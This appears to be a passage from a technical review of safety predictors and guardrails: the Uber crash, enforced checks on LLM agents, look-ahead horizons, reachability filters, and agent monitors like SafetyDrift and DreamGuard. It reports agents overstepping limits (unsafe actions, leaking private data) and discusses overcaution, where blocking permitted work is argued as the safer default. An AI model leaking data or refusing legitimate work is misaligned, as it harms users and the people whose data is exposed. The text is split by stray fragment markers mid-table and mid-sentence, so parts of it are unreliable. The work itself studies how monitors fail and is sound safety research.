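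In an earlier case, worry about false alarms caused the opposite problem by keeping a car from braking. In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
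|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The human operator starts to steer |

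Uber told the investigators it had added the suppression because the software might detect hazards that weren't there and make extreme manoeuvres. The one-second delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator a chance to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and it travelled about 19 metres before the delay ended. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Since the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, the software planned only a gentle slowdown.

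The NTSB found that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but the suppression reduced safety when combined with the rule against braking to soften a crash. Other failures preceded the suppression. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber later phased out the suppression and allowed the car to brake hard to make a crash less severe.

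Uber's software treated hard braking as risky and carrying on as the default. In San Francisco, the fallback was to stop. Each fallback was dangerous in the situation the car faced, so designers can't choose one and assume it will be safe everywhere.

### Advice compared with an enforced check

Designers could avoid blocking necessary actions by giving the agent a warning and leaving the decision to it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared this approach with an enforced check. They used a world model, which predicts what an action will do to the environment, and tested four language-model agents under three conditions:

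- With no prediction, the agent acted on its own judgement.
- With optional advice, the agent could ask the world model about an action and then do as it liked.
- With an enforced check, the system blocked any action whose predicted risk was too high. The agent received an explanation and proposed a revision, which went through the same check.

For example, if an agent tries to publish a report that still contains people's names, the enforced check should block publication until the agent proposes a version without them. In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

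The first environment consisted of digital workflows that limited which tools, data and resources the agent could use. Safety adherence and task completion are both scored from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when the agent breaks those limits, and the completion score gives credit for partly finished work.

| Agent | Score | No prediction | Optional advice | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
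| Qwen3.5-27B | Safety adherence | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| | Task completion | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Safety adherence | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| | Task completion | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Safety adherence | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| | Task completion | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Safety adherence | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| | Task completion | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

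The enforced check raised safety adherence for all four agents, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. The smallest gain may be partly chance, since three separate measurements of Qwen without predictions differed by up to 2 points. The effect on task completion varied widely. GLM gained 10.1 points of safety but lost 8.4 points of task completion, Qwen gained 8.3 and lost 1.2, and Gemini's task completion did not fall.

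Optional advice did much less, with safety adherence rising for two agents and falling for the other two. The agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Advice can also falsely reassure an agent. In one run, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish something.

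Qwen's safety adherence fell with advice and rose with the enforced check, whether Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the world model making the predictions. The gains from enforcement were only 2.7 and 3.7 points.

The second environment was a set of simulated household tasks, and its results were mixed. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task and the percentage in which the researchers could confirm that it did so safely.

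| Agent | Result | No prediction | Optional advice | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Finished | 77.6% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| | Finished safely | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Finished | 96.2% | 96.8% | 92.6% |
| | Finished safely | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Finished | 98.7% | 96.6% | 94.2% |
| | Finished safely | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Finished | 97.5% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
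| | Finished safely | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Under the enforced check, Gemini finished safely much more often and GLM less often, while the other two changed little. Small differences are weak evidence here, because GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion was 5.5 percentage points lower when advice was available, even though it never asked for advice in the household tasks. The forecasts can't have caused that drop, so it probably reflects chance or the extra instructions about the advice tool. Only Gemini's gain and GLM's loss under the enforced check are larger than that drop.

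In one household run, an agent was pouring water when the system suggested a precaution that was impossible in the simulated home. The agent tried it, failed, and went on pouring. A suggested revision is useful only if the agent can carry it out, and the system needs to check what the agent does when a revision fails.

Enforcement also required much more computation. In the digital workflows, the average task used about 135,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) without predictions, 288,000 with optional advice, and 850,000 with the enforced check, 6.3 times the number without predictions. In the household tasks, the enforced check used about 3.2 times as many. Each check requires rereading the task's history and the safety rules, and each blocked action leads to a new proposal and another check. The enforced check did improve safety adherence in the digital workflows,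 although some of the gain persisted when the researchers corrupted the predictions.

### Whether to accept overcaution

The main argument for accepting overcaution is that some losses are permanent. An agent that wrongly refuses to delete a folder can still delete it later, but a mistaken deletion may destroy the only copy. Designers also can't list every danger in advance, and a crude check may stop some of the ones they forgot, as it did in the database tests. False alarms are common when catastrophes are rare, so overcaution causes a lot of delay, but for many office tasks the delay does little harm.

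Delaying a necessary action can also hurt people, and their losses may be as permanent as those caused by acting. In San Francisco, drivers had to swerve around stopped taxis. In Tempe, the designers had accepted slower responses to real hazards in order to reduce needless manoeuvres. Designers can easily overlook these harms if they count only what the agent does, because the log contains no action that caused them.

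The disagreement therefore depends largely on what happens while the agent waits. If nothing gets worse, a block costs little and overcaution is a reasonable price for protection against permanent loss. If the danger grows during the wait, the system has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. Let *p*(act) and *p*(wait) be the probabilities of catastrophe in each case, M the cost of a catastrophe and V the value of getting the task done. Blocking makes sense only if

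M · p(act) > M · p(wait) + V

Suppose a car has stopped in the middle of an intersection, where driving on has a 2% chance of causing a crash and staying has a 5% chance. A veto on any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a crash would keep the car there, even though staying is more dangerous. Driving on has the lower expected cost, whatever the values of M (the harm from a crash) and V (the value lost by waiting). If the car is still behind the stop line, where waiting has only a 0.1% chance of causing a crash, waiting can be better. With M at 1,000 and V at 5, driving on has an expected cost of 20, compared with 6 for waiting.

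Judging what is lost when an action is blocked requires a predictor that can estimate the danger of doing nothing. If a self-driving taxi's predictor is trained on labels that count only crashes in which the taxi was moving, it will always score standing still as close to zero danger. Designers would need to add labels for harms to other people and harms from delay, including some that don't appear in the taxi's own records, such as an ambulance arriving late because the taxi blocked its way.

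Asking a person makes sense when the two risks are close, but only if the answer can arrive before waiting becomes dangerous. The operator in Tempe had one second and no alert. A car that may need help to cross an intersection should therefore request help before it enters, while it can still wait safely.

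## How far ahead must a predictor look?

A danger predictor must warn while the agent can still escape, so the predictor's horizon must be at least as long as escape takes. With a shorter horizon, it flags only states the agent can no longer escape. If the horizon is much longer, the predictor flags places the agent needs to visit and relies on guesses about what the agent will do later.

### The last moment to act

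Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stopped lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second. The car needs 15/7.5 = 2 seconds to stop, and in that time it travels 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres. At full speed it would cover those 15 metres in one second, so it must start braking at least one second before it would otherwise hit the lorry. If the warning comes only half a second before then, the lorry is 7.5 metres away, and the car hits it at about 10.6 metres per second even with full braking.

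The necessary warning time depends on the situation. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that needs 15 metres to stop can just avoid a collision if the warning comes one second before impact. At 30 metres per second, with the same braking, the car needs 60 metres to stop, so a one-second warning comes 30 metres too late.

Once the slower car is less than 15 metres from the lorry and can't steer around it, its state is irrecoverable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that every sequence of actions from an irrecoverable state reaches a violation within H\* steps. The car's unavoidable crash takes longest to happen, about two seconds, when it brakes as hard as it can from just under 15 metres. If the car chooses an action ten times a second, H\* is about 20 steps.

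An agent with a perfect model of its environment never has to look more than H\* steps ahead. If every sequence of actions leads to a violation within that time, the state is irrecoverable. Otherwise, the agent can still avoid a violation. The designers only need to specify what counts as a violation, because the agent can work out which states are irrecoverable. But this assumes a limit on how long an inevitable failure can take to arrive, and some slow harms in computer tasks may have no such limit.

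### How large a penalty must be

The intrinsic fear algorithm penalizes predicted danger. Thomas and colleagues penalize only the violation itself and work out how large the penalty must be to keep the agent out of irrecoverable states too. In their calculation, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, γ is the discount factor, and each action has only one possible result. An agent that maximizes its discounted reward will then prefer any safe action to any action that leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state, provided that

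C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H\* − r_max

The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn r_max for at most H\* steps and then receives −C forever, so its total is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H\*) − Cγ^H\*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever. Even if it earns only r_min at every step, its total is r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring this to be the larger total and rearranging gives the condition on C.

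The table shows the result for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

| H\* | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 |
| 500 steps | 151 |

The required penalty grows exponentially because discounting reduces the weight of distant outcomes. If designers underestimate H\*, the agent may choose a route that it predicts will be fatal. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps and then ends in an unavoidable crash, while a safe route gives 0.5 per step forever. With C at 0.11, the fatal route has a discounted value of about 59, compared with 50 for the safe one.

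Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. Their algorithm learned several models of how the robot moves and trained the policy largely on 10-step runs predicted by these models, which worked slightly better than 5-step runs. Its rewards were similar to or higher than those of four methods without such models, including *Recovery RL* and the action masking of Srinivasan and colleagues, and it had a fraction of the violations. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent learned to earn reward more slowly, so designers can't simply choose an enormous C to be sure of covering H\*.

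The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm tested in the experiments. With a learned model, the proof assumes that the agent predicts a set of next states that always includes the true one, and plans for the worst state in that set. In the experiments, the agent instead averaged over its models, because planning for the worst made it too conservative and hampered exploration.

### The horizon hidden in a discount factor

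A safety critic with discount factor γ gives a score of γ^k to a failure that is certain to happen in *k* steps. A veto with threshold ε triggers only when γ^k is greater than ε, so γ and ε together set the horizon.

Thomas and colleagues list the tuned discounts and thresholds for the methods they compared with their own. These values determine how close an inevitable failure must be before a perfectly trained critic would trigger an intervention.

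| Task | Discount | Threshold | Certain failure triggers a response within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 steps |
| Cheetah | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 steps |
| Ant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Humanoid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 step |

For Hopper, a one-legged robot, an action that is certain to cause a fall three steps later scores 0.6³ = 0.216, so it passes. Even an action with a 50% chance of causing a fall on the next step scores only 0.3, which doesn't exceed the threshold. Real critics make errors, so they may respond earlier or later than these scores imply.

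These settings make the comparison harder to interpret, because the researchers' own agent simulated 10 steps ahead while the critics it was compared with gave little weight to anything beyond the next few. Its advantage may come partly from the longer horizon and not only from having a model. The researchers tried discounts from 0.5 to 0.7 in tuning, and even the longest-range combination of settings would respond to a failure that was certain to happen only if it was at most four steps away.

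Raising the discount extends the horizon. With a discount of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.3, a perfect critic would respond to a certain failure up to 119 steps away. *Recovery RL* includes maps of a critic's scores in simple navigation tasks. Higher discounts made the danger score rise more gradually near obstacles, which gave the agent earlier warning. But when the discount was too high, large scores spread so far that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

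### Warnings that come too late

Lipton and colleagues first used a fear radius of 5 steps in Cart-Pole, the game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and it proved too short. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept dropping the pole. In the bad runs, the predictor gave a danger score above zero for exactly the last five moves before each catastrophe, when the pole could no longer be saved. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished slightly risky states from hopeless ones. When the researchers widened the radius to 20, the agent far outperformed an ordinary one.

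"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" concludes that intrinsic fear doesn't seem to help if it penalizes only states in which catastrophe is already inevitable. Such a penalty increases the punishment for the catastrophe but doesn't mark the earlier states in which a different move would have helped. The evidence is informal because it comes from inspecting individual runs, and the paper doesn't compare catastrophe rates with and without a penalty on those earlier states. A fear radius of 5 steps before a catastrophe was enough in the paper's hill-climbing game, where the player can back away from the edge in a few moves.

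Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a last-moment change of course can prevent it. Entering the forbidden zone in Pong is locally avoidable, but losing a point often isn't.

The distinction affects who can supply the training labels. To label locally avoidable catastrophes, a person only needs to notice that one is imminent and know an action that prevents it, which takes no skill at the game. For other catastrophes, the person must recognize a losing position long before the loss. A predictor that imitates someone who can't do this will also warn too late. Saunders and colleagues note that driving involves both kinds, and they expect their method to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

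### What a longer horizon costs

The simplest drawback of a longer horizon is a larger danger zone. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner moves 10 centimetres per step, and any place from which it could reach the stairs within the horizon counts as dangerous. On an open floor, the danger zone covers about 6 square metres with a horizon of 20 steps and 39 square metres with 50. In a small flat, that may include every room and the charger. The limit Lipton and colleagues proved on lost reward then guarantees little, because even the best policy spends nearly all its time in the danger zone.

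A predictor trained on real outcomes gives lower scores to places from which the robot rarely falls. But the further ahead it looks, the more its score depends on the agent's later choices. At 15 metres per second, a car 10 metres from a lorry will crash whatever the driver does, but a car 500 metres away will crash only if the driver fails to brake. With a bad enough policy, a long horizon makes every state look dangerous. If a clumsy robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step wherever it is, its chance of falling is 18% within 20 steps and over 99% within 500. Scores near 1 everywhere are accurate forecasts for that policy, but the robot can't use them to choose which way to go.

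If the predictor relies on a learned model, errors also compound, because the model bases each prediction on the one before. If each step has a 1% chance of sending the prediction badly wrong, 82% of 20-step predictions avoid such an error, but only 37% of 100-step predictions do. Thomas and colleagues note that the imagined runs in their own method should ideally be longer than H\*, but that longer runs allow more errors to build up.

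In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the look-ahead used in training affects a predictor's warnings. They trained a predictor to estimate how unsafe a humanoid robot would become under its existing policy. Each training example covered a random number of future steps and used the predictor's own estimate for the rest. They trained every predictor in simulation. They tested the method on two tasks, keeping balance and keeping balance while avoiding flying balls, first in simulation and then on a real Unitree G1.

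The table shows the warning time as a percentage of the longest warning possible in each run.

| Average look-ahead in training | Balance, simulated | Balls, simulated | Balance, real | Balls, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 100.0% | 99.4% | 80.9% | 73.6% |
| 20 steps | 100.0% | 98.6% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| 2 steps | 56.5% | 44.8% | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| 1 step | 26.4% | 23.9% | 74.3% | 41.3% |

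In simulation, a longer look-ahead gave much earlier warnings. It also cut the share of doomed states that the predictor classified as safe, from 47% to 0.2% in the balance task. One reason is that one-step training learns slowly, because each update carries information about a fall only one step further back in time.

Nearly all the benefit came from the first 20 steps. Lowering the maximum look-ahead from 200 steps to 50 made little difference. The researchers suggest matching the average look-ahead to the usual time between the first sign of trouble and the failure.

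On the real robot's balance task, the advantage of a long look-ahead disappeared. The two-step predictor had the highest average, though the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy body sensors made the robot's distant future hard to predict. Looking further ahead still helped with the balls because they followed smooth paths that cameras tracked accurately. Warning time doesn't measure false alarms, so a predictor that always sounded the alarm would score 100%. But in the simulated balance task, the error in the predicted safety values also fell, from 1.00 with one step of look-ahead to 0.09 with 100.

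### Asking whether the agent can stay safe forever

Designers can avoid choosing a horizon by asking whether any policy could keep the agent safe forever. Control theorists call the best-known version of this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts with a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if state *s* is a failure and positive otherwise. For the car, ℓ could be the distance to the lorry. The value of a state is the worst margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on, and it satisfies the equation

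V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}

where *s′* is the next state and the maximum is over all actions. If V(s) is negative, the agent is doomed to fail whatever it does. The equation keeps only the worst moment instead of adding up discounted danger, so an unavoidable failure 500 steps away makes V negative just as surely as one 5 steps away.

For a car that can brake but not steer, V is the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance. At 15 metres per second and 20 metres from the lorry, V is 20 − 15 = 5, so the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. At 30 metres per second and 50 metres away, V is 50 − 60 = −10, so a crash is inevitable even though the lorry is further away. The same function works at both speeds, whereas a fixed horizon would need adjusting.

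*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) uses the technical term "backward reachable set of the failure" for the states with negative values. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call a state viable if some policy can keep the agent safe forever starting from that state. Both terms define the same boundary as v\* did earlier, between states with and without an escape.

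A safety filter based on V lets the task policy act while V is comfortably positive and otherwise switches to the policy that maximizes V. This allows the agent to work close to danger, but only if the backup policy can perform the escape that V is based on. If the brakes are weaker than expected, a car that waits until V reaches zero will crash. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters with a safety threshold δ that the designer sets. With δ at 3 metres, the slower car would start braking 18 metres from the lorry instead of 15.

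### The horizon returns when V is learned

Computing V exactly requires a model of the environment and a grid covering every combination of its variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. The Unitree G1 has 37 joints and other degrees of freedom, so researchers must approximate V with a neural network.

Like the equation for v\*, the one for V has more than one solution, and a common remedy is again to add a discount:

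V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}

This version has a single solution, but it brings back a hidden horizon. Suppose the margin is 1 in every safe state and −1 after a failure, and failure is certain in *k* steps. Then V = 1 − 2γ^k. With γ at 0.99, V is negative only within 68 steps of failure, so a doomed state 69 steps away counts as safe. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 6 steps. Researchers often raise γ towards 1 during training to reduce this error.

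*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) points out that earlier discounted equations of this kind changed the meaning of reachability. It proposes one that keeps the boundary between safe and doomed states in the right place, and its results in numerical tests closely match exact solutions. Chen and colleagues instead keep learning stable by sometimes ignoring the predictor's estimate of what happens after the look-ahead ends. But when they ignored it too often, the share of doomed states classified as safe in the balance task rose from 0.2% to 17.5%.

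*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) shows that an ordinary value function can also separate safe states from doomed ones. The agent earns 1 for every step without a violation, and the episode ends when one occurs. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A state that must fail within *k* steps is worth at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), which is less. The designer sets a threshold between these two values, and the agent then only has to check that the value of its next state is above it.

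Whether this works in practice depends on how long an unavoidable failure can take to arrive. If the longest possible delay is 10 steps, doomed states are worth at most 9.6, and the learned values can be wrong by up to 45 without breaking the proof. At 100 steps, doomed states can be worth up to 63 and the permitted error is 18. At 500 steps, the figures are 99.3 and 0.33. With a one-step check, the agent doesn't have to plan far ahead, but its learned values must be far more accurate when failures can take a long time to arrive.

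In Cart-Pole, Tan and colleagues also found a trade-off between how often a learned function met the mathematical conditions for safety and how many states it classified as safe. At the extreme, a function that classified every state as unsafe would meet the conditions everywhere but be useless. One learned version classified 77% of states as safe but met the conditions in only 48% of states. Another met them in 75% but classified only 48% of states as safe.

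### What these methods need

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning a good value function takes many samples. This makes it hard to guarantee safety while the agent is still learning from a limited number of attempts.

Luo and Ma avoided failures during training by starting from a policy that was already safe but earned little reward. Their algorithm learns a barrier certificate, a function that is positive or zero at the start and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever the function isn't negative, the policy's next step must keep it from becoming negative, so the agent can never enter an unsafe state. The algorithm collects data inside the certified region, improves its model, and tries to certify a larger region.

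In small simulated tasks with two to four variables, this method produced no violations during training, while earlier methods had hundreds before they earned good rewards. The result requires a model whose predicted range always includes the actual outcome. Luo and Ma say they don't offer a complete formal guarantee because the neural networks are too hard to verify.

### Learning reachability from images

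For many failures, nobody can write down a useful margin. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. If the arm pulls the bottom of the bag up too quickly, a spill becomes inevitable before any sweets have fallen out.

Their method learns everything it needs from camera images and records of actions:

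1. Train a world model on successful, random and unsafe behaviour, so that it can predict how the scene will change.
2. Train a classifier on images of safe and failed states, and use its output as the margin.
3. Learn V and a safety policy from runs imagined by the world model.
4. Let the safety policy take over when V indicates that the robot is about to enter a doomed state.

The resulting monitor had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy that imitated demonstrations. On a real robot arm, the filter let a person move the bag freely but corrected movements that would have spilled the sweets, even when the bag was an unfamiliar colour.

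Nakamura and colleagues warn that any assurance applies only to the world as the model represents it. In one test, they stopped imagined runs after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, so that the model wouldn't drift too far from its training data. V still covers later steps because its estimate for the final state stands in for the rest of the future, but that estimate may be wrong.

Later work describes how such filters can fail. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) considers a world model trained on data in which the robot never enters the failure region, so its imagined futures are unreliable there. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found that when V learns only from the safety policy's behaviour, its estimates are inaccurate for the task policy's actions. A filter has to judge those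 actions to correct them smoothly.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to walking robots, combining camera images with measurements of the robot's own body. Its world model learns to predict the next three states from three consecutive states and the actions taken in them. The filter receives a prediction only one step ahead, because V is supposed to account for everything after that.

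### Dead ends in medical and shipping records

Researchers in some fields cannot experiment with dangerous actions, so they learn from records of what people did. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) looked for dead ends, conditions from which an intensive-care patient would die whatever treatment followed. Their rule limits how often a policy may choose a treatment, with a stricter limit the more likely the treatment is to lead to a dead end. In records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they found evidence of dead ends and of differences between the treatments given and those their method classified as secure.

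Medical records can't prove that a patient was beyond help, because nobody knows what an untried treatment would have done. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average. Doctors can then choose a more pessimistic estimate to get earlier warnings, though this may also produce more false alarms.

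*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends reachability to harms that are acceptable in small amounts. The agent has a budget for future costs, and a state counts as safe if some policy can keep the expected discounted cost within the remaining budget. In the simplest version, an agent that has a budget δ and incurs a cost *c* has (δ − *c*)/γ left for the next step, where γ is the discount factor. A smaller budget makes the agent more cautious, and every state that counts as safe has at least one permitted action.

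The method matched or outperformed earlier ones while keeping costs within the limit, both on standard benchmarks and on historical ship movements in the crowded Singapore Strait, where learning by trial and error would be too dangerous. But because the budget covers discounted costs, distant harm still counts for little. With γ at 0.99, a collision 500 steps away uses less than 1% as much of the budget as an immediate one.

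## Can a predictor see harm that arrives late or builds up slowly?

Guardrails in 2026 can sometimes warn a few steps before a language-model agent causes harm, mainly when the harm builds up in a familiar way, as in a leak of private data. There is little evidence that they can predict harm that arrives long after the action that caused it. Most tests score only what happens within a single task, so they would rarely reveal this ability even if a guardrail had it.

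### Delayed, cumulative and unrecorded harm

Chen and colleagues describe a case of delayed harm. An agent setting up a coding project needs a different version of Python, so it changes the version that the operating system uses. The project now runs, so the change looks like a harmless upgrade. But package managers and other services depended on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the whole system.

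Sometimes the agent's history shows that a planned action would cause harm. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has set up a graphics program requiring a certain driver. For a later task, the agent plans to install a newer driver, which would break the earlier setup.

Cumulative harm comes from steps that look harmless one at a time. In an example from Dhodapkar and Pishori, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves what it finds to a file and sends the team a message that includes the raw data. Each step is routine, but together they leak private information. Harm can also build up through repetition, as when an agent makes a thousand small payments that nobody would question individually.

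Harm that arrives late or builds up slowly goes unrecorded if the log ends first. Suppose an agent changes the system's Python at step 8 and finishes at step 12, and the change makes that night's backup fail. The log contains no catastrophe, so the labelling method of Lipton and colleagues would mark all 12 states as safe. This is worse than having no example, because it trains the predictor to treat changing the system's Python as harmless. Collecting more logs that end too early reinforces the error.

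Safety tests can have the same gap. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of language model and agent software on 328 office tasks with planted risks. Agents did something unsafe in 68% of the 6,560 runs, and completed the task in 97% of those unsafe runs. Each run started in a fresh, isolated copy of the system, and the researchers judged it only on its own records. One harm they tested for was persistent contamination, meaning changes that would outlast the task. Their checker can find such a change at the end of a run, but no later task starts from the altered system, so the test can't measure the damage that would follow.

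### SafetyDrift and the steps to a leak

SafetyDrift, a monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori, deals with cumulative harm by tracking what the agent has done so far. It records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only rise during a task. Twelve fixed rules assign each combination one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent that has seen sensitive data and then takes an irreversible action over the network, such as sending an email, reaches the "violated" level.

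The monitor models these levels as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, one the agent can never leave, because a sent email can't be unsent.

A simplified version with three states shows how the forecast works. An agent is "clean" until it reads private data, then "exposed", and "violated" once it sends the data out. Suppose past runs give these probabilities for each step:

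| Current state | Next: clean | Next: exposed | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let C(h) and E(h) be the chances of a violation within *h* steps for a clean agent and an exposed one. Both are 0 when *h* is 0, and after that

E(h) = 0.1 + 0.9 · E(h − 1)

C(h) = 0.8 · C(h − 1) + 0.2 · E(h − 1)

The chance of a violation within five steps is about 41% for an exposed agent, meaning one that has read private data, and 15% for a clean one. A monitor with a 40% threshold therefore lets a clean agent continue and intervenes as soon as the agent reads private data. On average, this is ten steps before the leak would have happened.

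The real monitor gave warnings 3.7 steps ahead on average, and most came between two and seven steps ahead. Dhodapkar and Pishori achieved this by estimating a separate chain for each type of task. In research and communication work, an agent at the second-lowest risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every risk level.

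The 3.7 steps don't show that the monitor can recognize a leak in progress. The simple rule described earlier, which flags every communication and data-handling task, would have matched the monitor's score in the test and could have given its warning at the first step.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This is because their chain has no state for a finished task. If an exposed agent in the example had a 10% chance of finishing at each step, as well as a 10% chance of a violation, its chance of ever committing one would be 50% instead of 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that their result applies only to agents that run indefinitely.

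The rules also leave out a lot of harm. An agent that has seen only public data counts as safe whatever it does, even if it replaces the system's Python. The monitor tracks only the most sensitive item the agent has seen, so reading ten thousand private records raises the risk level no more than reading one.

### DreamGuard's running memory

*DreamGuard* replaces the handwritten risk levels with a learned summary of the run. A recurrent neural network updates this summary after each step, so the system doesn't have to reread the whole history, and a check takes about 25 milliseconds. Before each action, the network predicts what the summary would be afterwards and calculates two scores from that prediction. One estimates whether the action is itself hazardous, and the other whether the run is heading towards a hazard.

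The second score is trained on labels that rise as the hazardous action approaches. The label is 0.26 three steps before the action, 0.51 two steps before and 1 on the last step before it. Any earlier step gets 0, the same as a step in a harmless run.

Because early signs of danger are weak, the system also keeps two averages of the second score, one over the last few steps and one that fades gradually. It combines them with the immediate-hazard score. Leaving out the weights that the real system uses, the formula is

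combined risk = 1 − (1 − immediate score) × (1 − fading average) × (1 − recent average)

Scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 give a combined risk of 0.62, so several weak signs can add up to a strong one. The system blocks the action if the immediate score is high enough. If only the combined risk is high, it holds the action, which pauses the agent. Otherwise, it allows the action.

On held-out runs from the SafetyDrift data, *DreamGuard* intervened before the hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, with an average lead of 3.63 steps. That lead is longer than the three steps its labels cover, so it must have stopped some agents at points where its training target was 0. It may have recognized the type of task from the user's instruction, which it also receives.

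The lead was much shorter on three sets of tasks that the system had not trained on, averaging 0.27, 0.33 and 0.61 steps. In the set with the 0.61-step average, the system intervened early in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. These averages don't match the paper's definition of the lead, which covers early interventions only. Each of those comes at least one step ahead, so the average could not be below 1. If the figures count all other unsafe runs as zero, the early interventions in that set came about 1.75 steps ahead.

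The evidence that the system can foresee harm three or four steps ahead therefore comes from a single collection of simulated tasks. These results don't necessarily mean that its foresight fails on new tasks, because the three sets mostly contain immediate hazards, which leave less to foresee.

### SafePred's short- and long-term consequences

SafePred uses a general language model to predict, in words, how each proposed action will change the screen and how it will affect the rest of the task, including any obstacles or irreversible changes. The model then compares both predictions with a list of safety rules. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and plan.

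Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate the future step by step because errors build up in long simulations. In their tests, the model saw only the last seven steps of the agent's history, so it could miss a connection with something the agent had done earlier.

The researchers tested SafePred on 100 computer tasks and classified 44 of them as involving long-term risk, such as an agent storing a password in plain text or writing insecure code. The table shows the published percentages for these 44 tasks and the number of tasks each percentage represents.

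| Guardrail | Followed the safety rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% (41) | 22.7% (10) |
| General safety prompt | 100% (44) | 2.3% (1) |
| Safety rules shown to the agent | 93.2% (41) | 18.2% (8) |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.2% (41) | 6.8% (3) |
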